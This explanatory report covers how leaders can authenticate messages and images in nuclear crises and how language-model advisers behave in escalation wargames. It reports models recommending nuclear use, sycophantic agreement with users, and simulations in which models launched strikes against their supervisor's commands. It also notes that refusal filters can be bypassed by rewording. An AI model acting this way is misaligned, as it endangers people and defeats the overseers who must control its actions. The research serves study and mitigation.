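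## How can leaders tell genuine messages and images from fabricated ones in a crisis?

An attacker who can't break into a nuclear command network can still try to deceive the people who use it. They might forge an official order or message, alter intelligence such as a satellite photograph, or make a fake video that a leader will see on the news or a phone. Governments control both ends of an official channel, so they can protect its messages with cryptography. They control only part of the route that intelligence takes, and almost none of the route that a video takes to a leader.

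Launch orders are the hardest messages to fake because crews check them against sealed codes. Ordinary contact between governments is much easier to fake. During the Mumbai attacks of November 2008, a caller posing as India's foreign minister got through to Pakistan's president and threatened war. Pakistani newspapers later reported that the air force had gone on high alert. The hoax needed only a telephone and a plausible voice, which AI can now generate. In 2025 an impostor imitated Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and tried to get information from his foreign counterparts, according to the Lowy Institute's *Deepfakes, nuclear weapons*.

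States have also published false intelligence. After a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in July 2014, Russia's defence ministry released satellite images that supposedly showed Ukrainian missile launchers nearby. Independent investigators compared these with commercial images of the same places and, after months of work, concluded that the ministry's images were weeks older than it had claimed.

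### Could a deepfake mislead a president?

A deepfake is a video, image or sound recording convincingly altered or generated with AI. Dumbacher (2025) argues in the Foreign Affairs article *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* that one could help start a nuclear war. When American officials receive a missile warning, they look at sensor data and may also check foreign leaders' recent statements, foreign news and social media, so a deepfake could contaminate the evidence they use to verify the warning. A deepfake could also bypass these officials and reach the president directly. President Donald Trump sometimes reposts deepfakes from his phone, and a president can order a nuclear strike without consulting anyone. A leader who had just watched a convincing fake might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack.

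No public evidence shows that a deepfake has ever changed the readiness of nuclear forces. A fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons spread widely in March 2022, but they kept fighting. A cruder fake, an invented news story in which Israel threatened a nuclear attack, came closer to changing nuclear readiness in December 2016. Pakistan's defence minister read the story and replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel pointed out that the story was false, and nothing more happened.

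Many fakes now circulate whenever nuclear-armed states fight. In the India-Pakistan conflict of May 2025, a manipulated video showed a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets, and several Indian news outlets reported it as real. A month later, during the war between Israel and Iran, BBC fact-checkers found that the three most popular fake videos had more than 100 million views combined.

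A deepfake alone would probably not cause a launch, because satellites and radars would show no missiles. It is more dangerous alongside an ambiguous warning, because leaders who already expect war are more likely to believe a false alarm. *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026) summarises three scenarios in which Herbert Lin, an American specialist in cyber policy, makes a similar point. In them, fakes shape what leaders expect, contaminate intelligence and confuse the signals nuclear states use to show their intentions.

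Dumbacher wants participants in warning conferences to consider only verified, unaltered data. She also wants intelligence agencies to label anything AI has generated, as the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already does. Officials could adopt both rules quickly, but neither would undo the effect of a video the president had already seen. She also suggests giving intelligence staff a set time to validate information before a nuclear decision. That would be easy before an American first strike, but during an apparent attack it might mean waiting until the warheads landed. She considers this acceptable because American submarines could still retaliate.

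### A false alert through a genuine channel

On 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile that included the words "This is not a drill". Hawaii's emergency agency had sent it during an exercise. According to testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, the recording that started the exercise included the word "exercise" three times, but also "this is not a drill". The employee on duty believed the threat was real. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error* reports that the agency did not require a second officer to confirm an alert.

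Tulsi Gabbard, then a member of Congress, announced on Twitter at 8:19 that there was no missile. The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency first announced this a minute later, 13 minutes after the alert. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction through the system that had carried the alert, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*.

An authorised employee had sent the alert through the official system, so it was not forged and would have passed any check of the sender's identity. A second officer might have stopped it, and a cancellation message written in advance would have shortened the panic.

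### How a digital signature works

Authentication checks that a message comes from its stated sender and that nobody has altered it. A digital signature does this with two related numbers: a private key that only the sender has and a public key that anyone may have.

1. The sender's computer applies a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a number of fixed length. Changing a single letter produces a completely different number.
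2. The computer combines this hash with the private key to calculate the signature, and sends it with the message.
3. The receiver's computer calculates the hash again from the message that arrived. It then uses the public key to test whether the signature fits that hash.
4. If it fits, the computer checks a counter or time stamp inside the message, to make sure that nobody has resent an old one.

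In RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, suppose the sender picks the prime numbers 3 and 11. The public key consists of their product, 33, and the number 3, while the private key is 7. If the hash is 4, the signature is the remainder after dividing 4⁷ by 33, which is 16. The receiver cubes 16, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. A forger needs the 7, and can only work it out by splitting 33 into its two primes. This is easy for 33, but a modern RSA key uses a product more than 600 digits long, and nobody is publicly known to have split one.

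The fourth step matters because a signature stays valid after the situation has changed. An intruder could record a genuine order to raise the alert level and send it again a year later. With a counter, a receiver that last accepted message 44 rejects anything numbered 44 or lower but still accepts 48 if messages 45 to 47 were lost. If an intruder blocked message 45 and delivered it a day later, the receiver might still accept it, so the message also needs an expiry time. A submarine with an inaccurate clock could then reject a genuine order, which is a reason to set generous time limits on messages that must get through.

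American launch orders carry authentication codes that sender and crew both hold. Anyone who can check a message with such a shared secret can also forge one. Digital signatures avoid this problem, because a spy who steals the public key from a submarine can't sign anything with it. But signatures take longer to send, and the newest kinds are very long.

A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed that exact message, but not that the message is true or that the right person used the key. An intruder who controls the sender's computer can make it sign anything. Even a properly signed report of a missile attack may be false if the sensor or officer behind it is unreliable.

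### Has AI weakened these signatures?

In 2026, AI systems found new attacks on several signature schemes. None of the published results would let anyone forge a message under a current standard, but OpenAI and Anthropic have found other weaknesses that they are keeping secret.

The first scheme affected was HAWK, a candidate for a new standard. In July, Anthropic published an attack on it that a researcher had developed with Claude Mythos Preview. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* (2026) reports that the attack cut the estimated effort to break HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, and that HAWK's developers withdrew the scheme the next day. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the attack doesn't work on Falcon, a related scheme that is becoming a standard.

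In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents found a way to forge signatures from obsolete 1,024-bit RSA keys that is about 1,600 times more efficient than the best earlier attack. The Russian-language article *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports that the attacker must control about half of the data block being signed, and that the method does not threaten keys of 2,048 bits or more. The attack matters to nuclear forces only if some old device still uses 1,024-bit keys.

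The third result concerned ML-DSA, a standard that should resist quantum computers, which could in principle break RSA. ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum method for solving some of these problems, but it is faster than earlier methods only at enormous sizes. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the method would need a computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. At the sizes in use, older attacks work better, but they are also impractical. Anthropic did say that the result had lowered its long-term confidence in this type of lattice, in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

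The secret findings are more worrying. In December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses didn't affect the post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. American agencies agreed that there was no immediate and widespread danger, but The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that the agencies didn't name the affected systems.

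P-256, a popular signature key based on elliptic curves, is under suspicion. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* says that from 15 March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting website certificates that depend on an authority's P-256 key. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer quoted in *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026), thinks P-256 probably belongs to a family of curves that the discoveries have partly weakened, but he sees no sign of a practical break.

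The table compares the main options for a very slow link of 200 bits per second, a plausible rate for the very-low-frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines. It counts only the signature or code.

| Method | Size | Time to send | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit code from a shared secret | 32 bytes | About 1 second | Doesn't use the mathematics behind these signatures |
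| P-256 signature | 64 bytes | About 3 seconds | Google is phasing out authorities' keys; no known practical break |
| RSA signature, 2,048-bit key | 256 bytes | About 10 seconds | No published break; a quantum computer could break it |
| ML-DSA-87 signature | 4,627 bytes | About 3 minutes | Only impractical attacks known |
| SLH-DSA signature, smallest version | 7,856 bytes | About 5 minutes | The lattice result doesn't affect it |

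On the slowest links, a digital signature would delay a launch order by three minutes. That is a serious delay, so shared codes remain a sensible choice there. Signatures are much better suited to satellites, cables and software updates.

On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems, which include military command and control, to move faster to post-quantum methods. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the agency prioritized firmware, the basic software built into a device, because engineers may be unable to replace a device's signature check after purchase. Stern (2026) sets out the NSA's approved list, which includes ML-DSA-87 for general use and two hash-based schemes, LMS and XMSS, for signing software and firmware.

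Cryptographers who reviewed the lattice papers recommend combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. A receiver could demand both an ML-DSA and an SLH-DSA signature, so a forger would have to break both. But a fault in either check would then block a genuine message. The added protection is worth that risk for software updates, because a late update usually does less harm than a malicious one, but it may not be for an order to stand down.

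### Provenance records for cameras and satellites

Photographs and videos pass between many people, any of whom may crop or compress them. A provenance record is signed information attached to a file that describes the file's origin and edits. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), founded in 2021, whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC.

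A C2PA camera holds a private key in a protected chip. When someone takes a picture, it records details such as the time and the camera model, adds a hash of the image, and signs the whole record. An editing program that supports the standard adds a second signed record that describes the changes and refers to the first. A viewer's software then checks that the hash matches the picture, that each signature is valid, and that a recognised authority has certified the keys. The standard permits P-256 keys, among others, so some cameras may soon need new keys.

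Satellites could also sign each image before sending it down, so that an intruder at a ground station couldn't alter it unnoticed. But ground stations have to process raw images, for example to correct for the angle of view, and any change to the file breaks the match with the original hash. Each processing step would therefore need its own signed record, and the agency would have to keep the raw image so that analysts could repeat the processing. Both the records and the raw image are especially important if AI has sharpened the picture, because it may add details that the satellite never recorded.

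Records are easy to lose because many social platforms discard them when they compress an upload, and a screenshot creates a new file without one. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA record to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it was artificial. Companies can add an invisible watermark that leads back to a copy of the record in a database. The watermark survives some copying, but a skilled forger may remove it or transfer it to another picture. The database also has to be reachable during the crisis.

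A missing record is therefore weak evidence of forgery. Most genuine footage from a war zone will come from ordinary phones without one.

The camera may also sign something false. In 2025 a photographer used a Nikon camera's multiple-exposure mode to get it to sign a picture that another camera had taken. Nikon suspended the signing service and revoked its certificates.

Even a secure camera can record a staged scene. In April 1961, Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, showed the General Assembly's political committee a photograph of a bomber with Cuban air force markings. He believed it proved that Cuban pilots had rebelled and bombed their own airfields. The photograph was real, but the CIA had painted the markings on one of its own planes. A C2PA record would have correctly confirmed that a camera had photographed that aircraft in Florida. To expose the trick,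 someone would have had to examine the plane or find another source.

### Why deepfake detectors age quickly

A detector is a machine-learning model trained on genuine and fake examples to estimate whether a new file is fake. It has an advantage over a provenance record because it can examine any file, including an anonymous clip with no history.

Deepfake detectors perform much worse outside the laboratory. Deepfake-Eval-2024 tested leading open-source detectors on videos, recordings and images that people had shared online in 2024. On a standard measure of how well a model separates fakes from genuine files, the detectors scored 45 to 50% lower than on older test sets. Commercial products did better but fell short of human forensic analysts. The AI tools available to forgers have improved in the two years since then.

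Detectors can miss new fakes partly because they learn the traces of the generators in their training data, such as odd skin texture or unnatural pauses, and a new generator leaves different traces. Compression, cropping or filming a screen can also wipe out the small details a detector relies on. A forger who has a copy of the detector can keep trying until one fake passes. If the detector misses one fake in ten, a forger who makes 50 versions of a video can expect about five to pass.

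Suppose a video of a foreign leader announcing an attack is equally likely to be real or fake, and a detector is right 80% of the time on both real and fake videos. If the detector labels the video genuine, the video still has a one-in-five chance of being fake. A detector this accurate helps an analyst decide which of a thousand clips to examine first, but its result should carry very little weight in a decision about nuclear weapons.

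Provenance records are more useful for material that governments produce, because their agencies can require the records at every stage. For a video from an unknown source, the quickest good check may be to ask the government of the person shown, over a link that a forger can't imitate.

### Hotlines from 1963 to CATALINK

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The next year the two governments opened a direct link between Washington and Moscow. It used teleprinters, machines that send and print text, rather than the red telephone many people imagine. Each side wrote in its own language, which gave the other time to translate carefully and left a record of the exact words.

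The main cable of the Washington-Moscow hotline ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. The backup was necessary because a bulldozer in Denmark and a farmer's plough in Finland each cut the cable. Engineers added satellite links in the 1970s and later fax and computer messages.

Most links connect only two countries, although a crisis today could easily involve three or more nuclear states. Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) proposes a system for all of them. This American think tank developed the idea after a workshop in 2019. CATALINK would add to existing hotlines, and it has three parts:

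- The Puck is a simple device for sending text messages between leaders or their officials.
- The Broker connects the Puck to the outside world and chooses a route for each message.
- The fallback network, called ROCCS, stays permanently active and relays messages over several channels and radio wavelengths.

In such a mesh network, each station can pass messages to several others, so traffic can go around a destroyed one. Using different wavelengths helps because a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere disrupts some radio bands more than others. Text also helps because it can be sent over a slow link. A message of 1,000 characters is about 8,000 bits, which takes 40 seconds to send at 200 bits per second, a rate too slow for a video call. The Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK* promises delivery in minutes.

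Redundancy works best when the routes fail independently. If each of five routes has an independent 50% chance of surviving an attack, the chance that at least one survives is 97%. A 10% chance of a software flaw that disables all five lowers this to 87%. Adding a sixth route would raise the overall chance by about one percentage point, while halving the chance of the flaw would raise it by about five.

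Nautilus Institute (2020) describes a communication device with as few components as possible, which leaves fewer places for a flaw or a hidden backdoor. Because the design would be open source, engineers from rival states could inspect it and build the software themselves. The chips would be much harder to inspect, so a government could order more devices than it needs, take some apart, and choose at random which of the rest its leader will use.

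Each device would also need the other governments' public keys, and officials should exchange these in person before any crisis. Otherwise an impostor could supply a false key and sign messages that appear to come from a rival's leader. Even a correct key identifies only the device, so an agreed phrase or a trusted interpreter could help confirm who is using it.

The European Leadership Network considers CATALINK ready for nuclear states to evaluate. Switzerland and Germany are supporting the project through 2027. No nuclear-armed state has publicly adopted it, so it has no record of use in a crisis.

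### Silence, lies and true evidence that nobody believes

A rival may not answer a call during a crisis. Washington and Beijing have had a defence telephone link since 2008, although Dumbacher writes that they have no hotline. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Better engineering can make such silence less ambiguous, though it can't change the decision. If the receiving device automatically returns a signed receipt, the sender knows that the message has arrived and that the link still works. Without one, the sender might mistake a broken cable for hostility. A written message also lets a leader read an explanation without agreeing to talk, which may be politically easier.

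A rival may also lie over an authenticated line. In October 2022 Russia's defence minister called his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts and claimed that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that spreads radioactive material. Polina Sinovets, whose analysis Drollette summarises, argues that Russia wanted a pretext for using a nuclear weapon and hoped to deter attacks on its troops as they withdrew from Kherson. One photograph that Russia's foreign ministry published as evidence showed smoke detectors in Slovenia. International inspectors visited the sites Russia had named in Ukraine and found no sign of work on a dirty bomb.

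The calls still let Western governments reject the claim directly, and left no doubt about who was making it. A hotline is most useful for statements that the other side can check quickly. If a government reports that it has launched one test missile from a named site towards the open ocean, the other side can use its satellites and radars to confirm or disprove this within minutes. A promise that no attack is coming is much harder to check.

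The spread of fakes also makes it easier to dismiss true evidence, a problem that legal scholars call the "liar's dividend". A government caught moving missiles can call the pictures AI-generated, and a frightened leader may reject a genuine video of a rival offering a ceasefire. Digital signatures help with the ceasefire offer, because the rival's government can sign it. They help less with the missile pictures, because the government that moved the missiles can claim that someone stole the signing key or staged the scene.

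Stevenson faced this problem in October 1962, when he showed the Security Council aerial photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. The Soviet ambassador, Valerian Zorin, reminded him of the false Cuban bomber and refused to look. The photographs were accurate this time. Stevenson asked in reply whether the Soviet Union would let a United Nations team visit the sites.

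## Can AI advisers be made less likely to recommend escalation?

A language model can influence a nuclear decision without any connection to a weapon. During a crisis, an intelligence officer might ask one to condense 200 overnight reports into a page. A diplomat might ask how a rival would react to a blockade, and a planner might ask for a ranked list of responses. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) gives the example of a staff officer at U.S. European Command who enters data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. The commander still makes the decision, but may choose only from the options the model produced.

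Developers have demonstrated military versions of such tools for command work, including the American system Defense Llama and the Chinese system ChatBIT, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025). No public evidence shows that either has a role in nuclear planning, but that could change. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy researcher at Princeton quoted in Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time*, expects planners to have stronger reasons to rely on AI when timelines are very short.

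Experiments show that simple changes can make a model recommend force less often in a game, but there is much less evidence that these changes improve its advice.

### How the advice can go wrong

A language model produces text that is likely given its training and the question, so it can produce an invented fact as fluently as a real one. Its summary of a crisis might include a claim that a rival's submarines have left port when no source mentions this. It can also omit the one report that contradicts the rest, which is harder to catch because the reader would have to go through the original reports to find the omission.

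Models also tend to agree with their users. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often give higher ratings to answers that match their own views. A general who asks why a rival's exercise is preparation for an attack may get several persuasive reasons and no mention that it could be just an exercise. The main crisis experiments have not measured this tendency.

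The evidence on wording and consistency is better. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios written by experts. In 76 of these, a nuclear-armed state had five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, and using nuclear weapons. Each model answered each question five times, with the options shuffled, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

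All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An officer who asked a question only once would not see this inconsistency.

Wording had a smaller effect. The researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of nuclear answers rose by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 for GPT and GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. The country mattered more. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. This difference may not be a mistake, since some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early.

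Even the language of the prompt can affect what a model recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested prompts in Japanese. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

### The experiments of 2024

Much of the concern about AI advisers goes back to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In the study's game, eight copies of one language model each ran an imaginary country for 14 simulated days. Every day, each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a full nuclear attack, and another language model summarised the consequences. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times from each of three starting situations.

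All five models escalated at the start, even when no country had attacked another. In that neutral situation, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions and none of GPT-4's. The researchers were more worried by how sudden the escalation was, because they found no pattern for predicting it.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared three OpenAI models with 214 national security experts in a wargame about a crisis near Taiwan. The experts played American officials, and the models simulated teams of players. The game had no nuclear options. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, but the newer GPT-4 matched them on only 10 and GPT-4o on 9. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let a new AI weapon select targets.

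The models simulated committee discussions poorly. The simulated players kept up what the researchers call a "farcical harmony", and making them pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change the outcome.

### Nuclear crises with newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used more recent models and a longer game. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led two imaginary nuclear powers through 21 crises. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

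At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The only exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to simulate accidents.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened a strategic strike or went further | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
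|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 0% | 75% |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most under time pressure. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with a deadline. The deadline games also had different storylines, so time pressure may not fully explain the change. But anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have thought it far more cautious than it was in the deadline games.

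Planners might also want a model to predict a rival's next move. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions missed by an average of 85 points on a scale that went up to 1,000, which is fairly good. The predictions were worst when an opponent changed its behaviour. In one game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack based on GPT-5.2's record of rarely carrying out its threats, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear one. Predictions that work only while a rival behaves as before are of little use in a crisis. These models were also predicting other models, which may be easier or harder to predict than people.

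### Did the games invite escalation?

The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two sides' actions was bigger. A side that got five points ahead won outright. Nuclear combat destroyed forces on both sides, but a player could still win by using it. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, which Payne finds "somewhat alarming". The scoring probably explains part of this, because a player who conceded while the opponent advanced would have lost even more ground.

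A smaller experiment suggests that an AI's goals strongly affect whether it escalates. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute and let them set their own aims. The players avoided war, and did so again after one side, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

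League and Dawson contrast this with an explanation from nuclear policy analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame training data full of writing about deterrence and coercion. Both explanations could be right. The difference in results may have had other causes, because League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and their players wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a list.

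Each question in Jensen and colleagues' test stood alone, so no answer was rewarded. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers on escalation, although nuclear threats were much more common. Payne's 95% is higher partly because it is a share of games rather than of single answers, and his games averaged about 16 turns, or 32 decisions by the two players. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about half of such games would include it. The rest of the gap could come from the scoring, the deadlines, the choice of models or how the players react to each other.

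So the designs did encourage escalation, but this is only partly reassuring, because a government that consults a model in a crisis will also have an objective and often a deadline. Rivera and colleagues defend their game similarly, saying they expect real military users to give models goals and background too.

AI companies have released newer models since these tests, and there seem to be no public results on how those behave in nuclear crises.

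### Changing the instructions

Elbaum and Panter tested two simple remedies: changing the model's instructions and making its answers less random. They repeated Rivera and colleagues' game from the neutral starting situation with Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran ten games for each change. The game scores every action, from −2 for a peaceful step to 60 for a nuclear attack.

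| Change | Average escalation score per country | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Add a 50-word summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask the model to weigh its goals against the risk of provoking a rival | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask the model to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |
| Halve the randomness setting | 3.96 | 38% |
| Reduce the randomness setting almost to zero | 3.33 | 48% |

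The instruction to consider de-escalation worked best. It eliminated nuclear attacks, although there had been only about six in the ten original games. By the last day, that instruction and the lowest randomness setting had each cut the escalation score by about 40%. Countries still escalated to some extent after every change.

The wording of such instructions needs testing, because they can backfire. Lamparth and colleagues compared games with and without a list of the president's priorities: protecting American lives, limiting damage to the ships and avoiding escalation, in that order. With the list, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were less likely to hold fire. Perhaps the first two priorities outweighed the third.

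A model may also ignore an instruction. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. An instruction to consider de-escalation takes almost no effort to add and is worth including, but it gives weak protection, and any user who can edit the prompt can delete it.

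### Less random answers

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, then picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If a word has probability *q* at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature *T* is proportional to *q* raised to the power 1/*T*. Lower temperatures therefore favour the most likely word. The table shows this for an imaginary model that answers with a single word.

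| Temperature | "Wait" | "Threaten" | "Strike" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

Lowering the temperature nearly eliminates rare recommendations to strike, which may be why it helped in Elbaum and Panter's game. But if the model had originally recommended "threaten" 60% of the time and "wait" 30%, the same change would have made it recommend a threat every time.

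Consistent answers can also be aggressive. In Jensen and colleagues' test, Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of cases. A low temperature also hides the model's uncertainty. Asking the same question 20 times at a normal temperature and showing the officer how the answers split may be more useful, for example 12 recommending waiting and 8 recommending a threat.

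### Further training

After a model's initial training, developers train it further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Rivera and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 without this extra training. Nuclear attacks made up about 7% of its actions in the neutral situation, compared with none for the ordinary version. Its explanation for one attack included the words "We have it! Let's use it." This version was also bad at following instructions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from safety training.

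Payne suspects that this kind of training made GPT-5.2 cautious when it had no deadline. If so, the effect was limited, because the caution largely disappeared under time pressure. Rivera and colleagues also warn that others can undo safety training fairly easily.

Elbaum and Panter suggest training models on examples from international relations, but did not try it. Someone would have to decide the right answer for each example, and experts often disagree. If the trainers simply rewarded restraint, the model might recommend it even when a firm warning was more likely to prevent a war.

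### Sources that the reader can check

In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's prompt. The model can then cite a report for each claim, and an analyst can check the claim against the report. This should reduce invented facts and make the remaining ones easier to find. It doesn't help if the report is false or if the search misses another report that contradicts it.

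Retrieval may do less to reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter recommend it for giving models specialist knowledge but have not tested it. Their nearest test was the 50-word research summary, which lowered the score by only 8%. Asking the model to work through the problem helped much more than giving it background, at least when the background was this short.

### A second model that argues the opposite case

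Giving a second model the task of arguing against the first model's recommendation might counter the tendency to agree with the user. The second model should work from the same reports as the first, because a summary by the first model could pass on invented facts.

No published crisis experiment seems to have tested this remedy. Having one model play both sides looks unpromising. In Lamparth and colleagues' study, the simulated teams' discussions were harmonious, and even instructing the teams to disagree more did not make them choose like the experts. Models from different developers may do better, since Jensen and colleagues found significantly different answers on escalation in 27 of the 28 possible pairs of their eight models.

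The second model will also produce arguments against good advice, and these may be convincing. A president with ten minutes to decide could be worse off after reading two equally fluent essays for and against a strike. The second model is most useful when it identifies something a person can check, such as a report the first model left out.

### Refusing some tasks

A government could have a model decline to rank nuclear options but still answer other questions. Existing models won't do this unprompted. Jensen and colleagues found that models rarely refused in their test, even though many of the questions were about using nuclear weapons. The rule against ranking options should therefore be in separate software that checks each request before it reaches the model. Users could still get around it by asking for the "advantages and disadvantages" of each option, so the rule has to cover the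 purpose of a request as well as its wording.

Letting the AI company decide which requests to refuse has a different weakness, because the customer may object. In February 2026, according to Common Dreams, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth pressed Anthropic to give the military unrestricted use of Claude.

A more flexible approach lets the model pass a decision to a person when the model is likely to be wrong. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), which calls this "escalating", found that models differ greatly in when they do it and often misjudge their own accuracy. Giving them time to reason and telling them how much harm mistakes would cause made their choices nearly ideal, and further training helped more. But the tests used simple predictions with two possible answers. In a nuclear crisis, nobody can give the model a reliable figure for the harm a mistake would cause or check its accuracy against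 past cases.

### Only summarising

The strictest limit short of a ban is to let the model summarise but never predict or recommend. This removes the ranked list and the confident forecast, but a summary can still push a leader towards war. Suppose two reports describe troops moving to a border, and a third records that the rival announced the movements a month ago as an exercise. A summary that omits the third report would make an attack look much more likely, even though it recommends nothing.

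A safer summariser would cite a source for every sentence, put conflicting reports side by side, and list the reports it had not used. An analyst could check a page like this in a few minutes. Summarising looks like the easiest use of AI to defend in a live crisis, because people can check a summary against its sources but have no similar way to check a recommendation before it is too late.

### Why a lower score is not better judgement

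A program that always recommended doing nothing would score very well on avoiding escalation but would be useless as an adviser. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that their game doesn't measure whether countries achieved their aims, so their results can't show whether the model that escalated less gave better advice or just recommended less action.

The scores are also a poor guide to danger. In Rivera and colleagues' system, a nuclear attack adds 60 points and each peaceful step subtracts 2, so 30 peaceful steps cancel out a nuclear attack. In the neutral situation, Llama 2 had the lowest average score, 4.4, although it launched about four nuclear attacks in ten games. GPT-4 committed no violence but scored 9.8 because it took many more minor hostile actions.

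Winning is no better as a measure. Payne's study counted the side with more territory as the winner, even if it had used nuclear weapons to get it, and few leaders would call that a success. Predictable restraint does carry a real danger, though. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline that it played against another model, because its opponents learned that its restraint let them advance safely.

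A good adviser gives recommendations that depend on the facts of a scenario rather than its wording, and identifies which missing fact would matter most. Researchers could test for this by altering one detail of a scenario at a time and comparing the adviser's answers with those of a large group of experts. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and they list collecting expert answers among the next steps for research.

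### Should planners use language models at all?

Supporters think AI can be useful in planning while staying well away from launch decisions. Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, argues that it could help people understand "escalation pathways", the ways a crisis might grow, but that humans must make the decision to use nuclear weapons. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, formerly the State Department's lead expert on nuclear arms control with Russia, calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" because AI could greatly improve early warning, but he would also keep it out of the decision to use the weapons. Elbaum and Panter think calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, since officials already use them and simple changes help.

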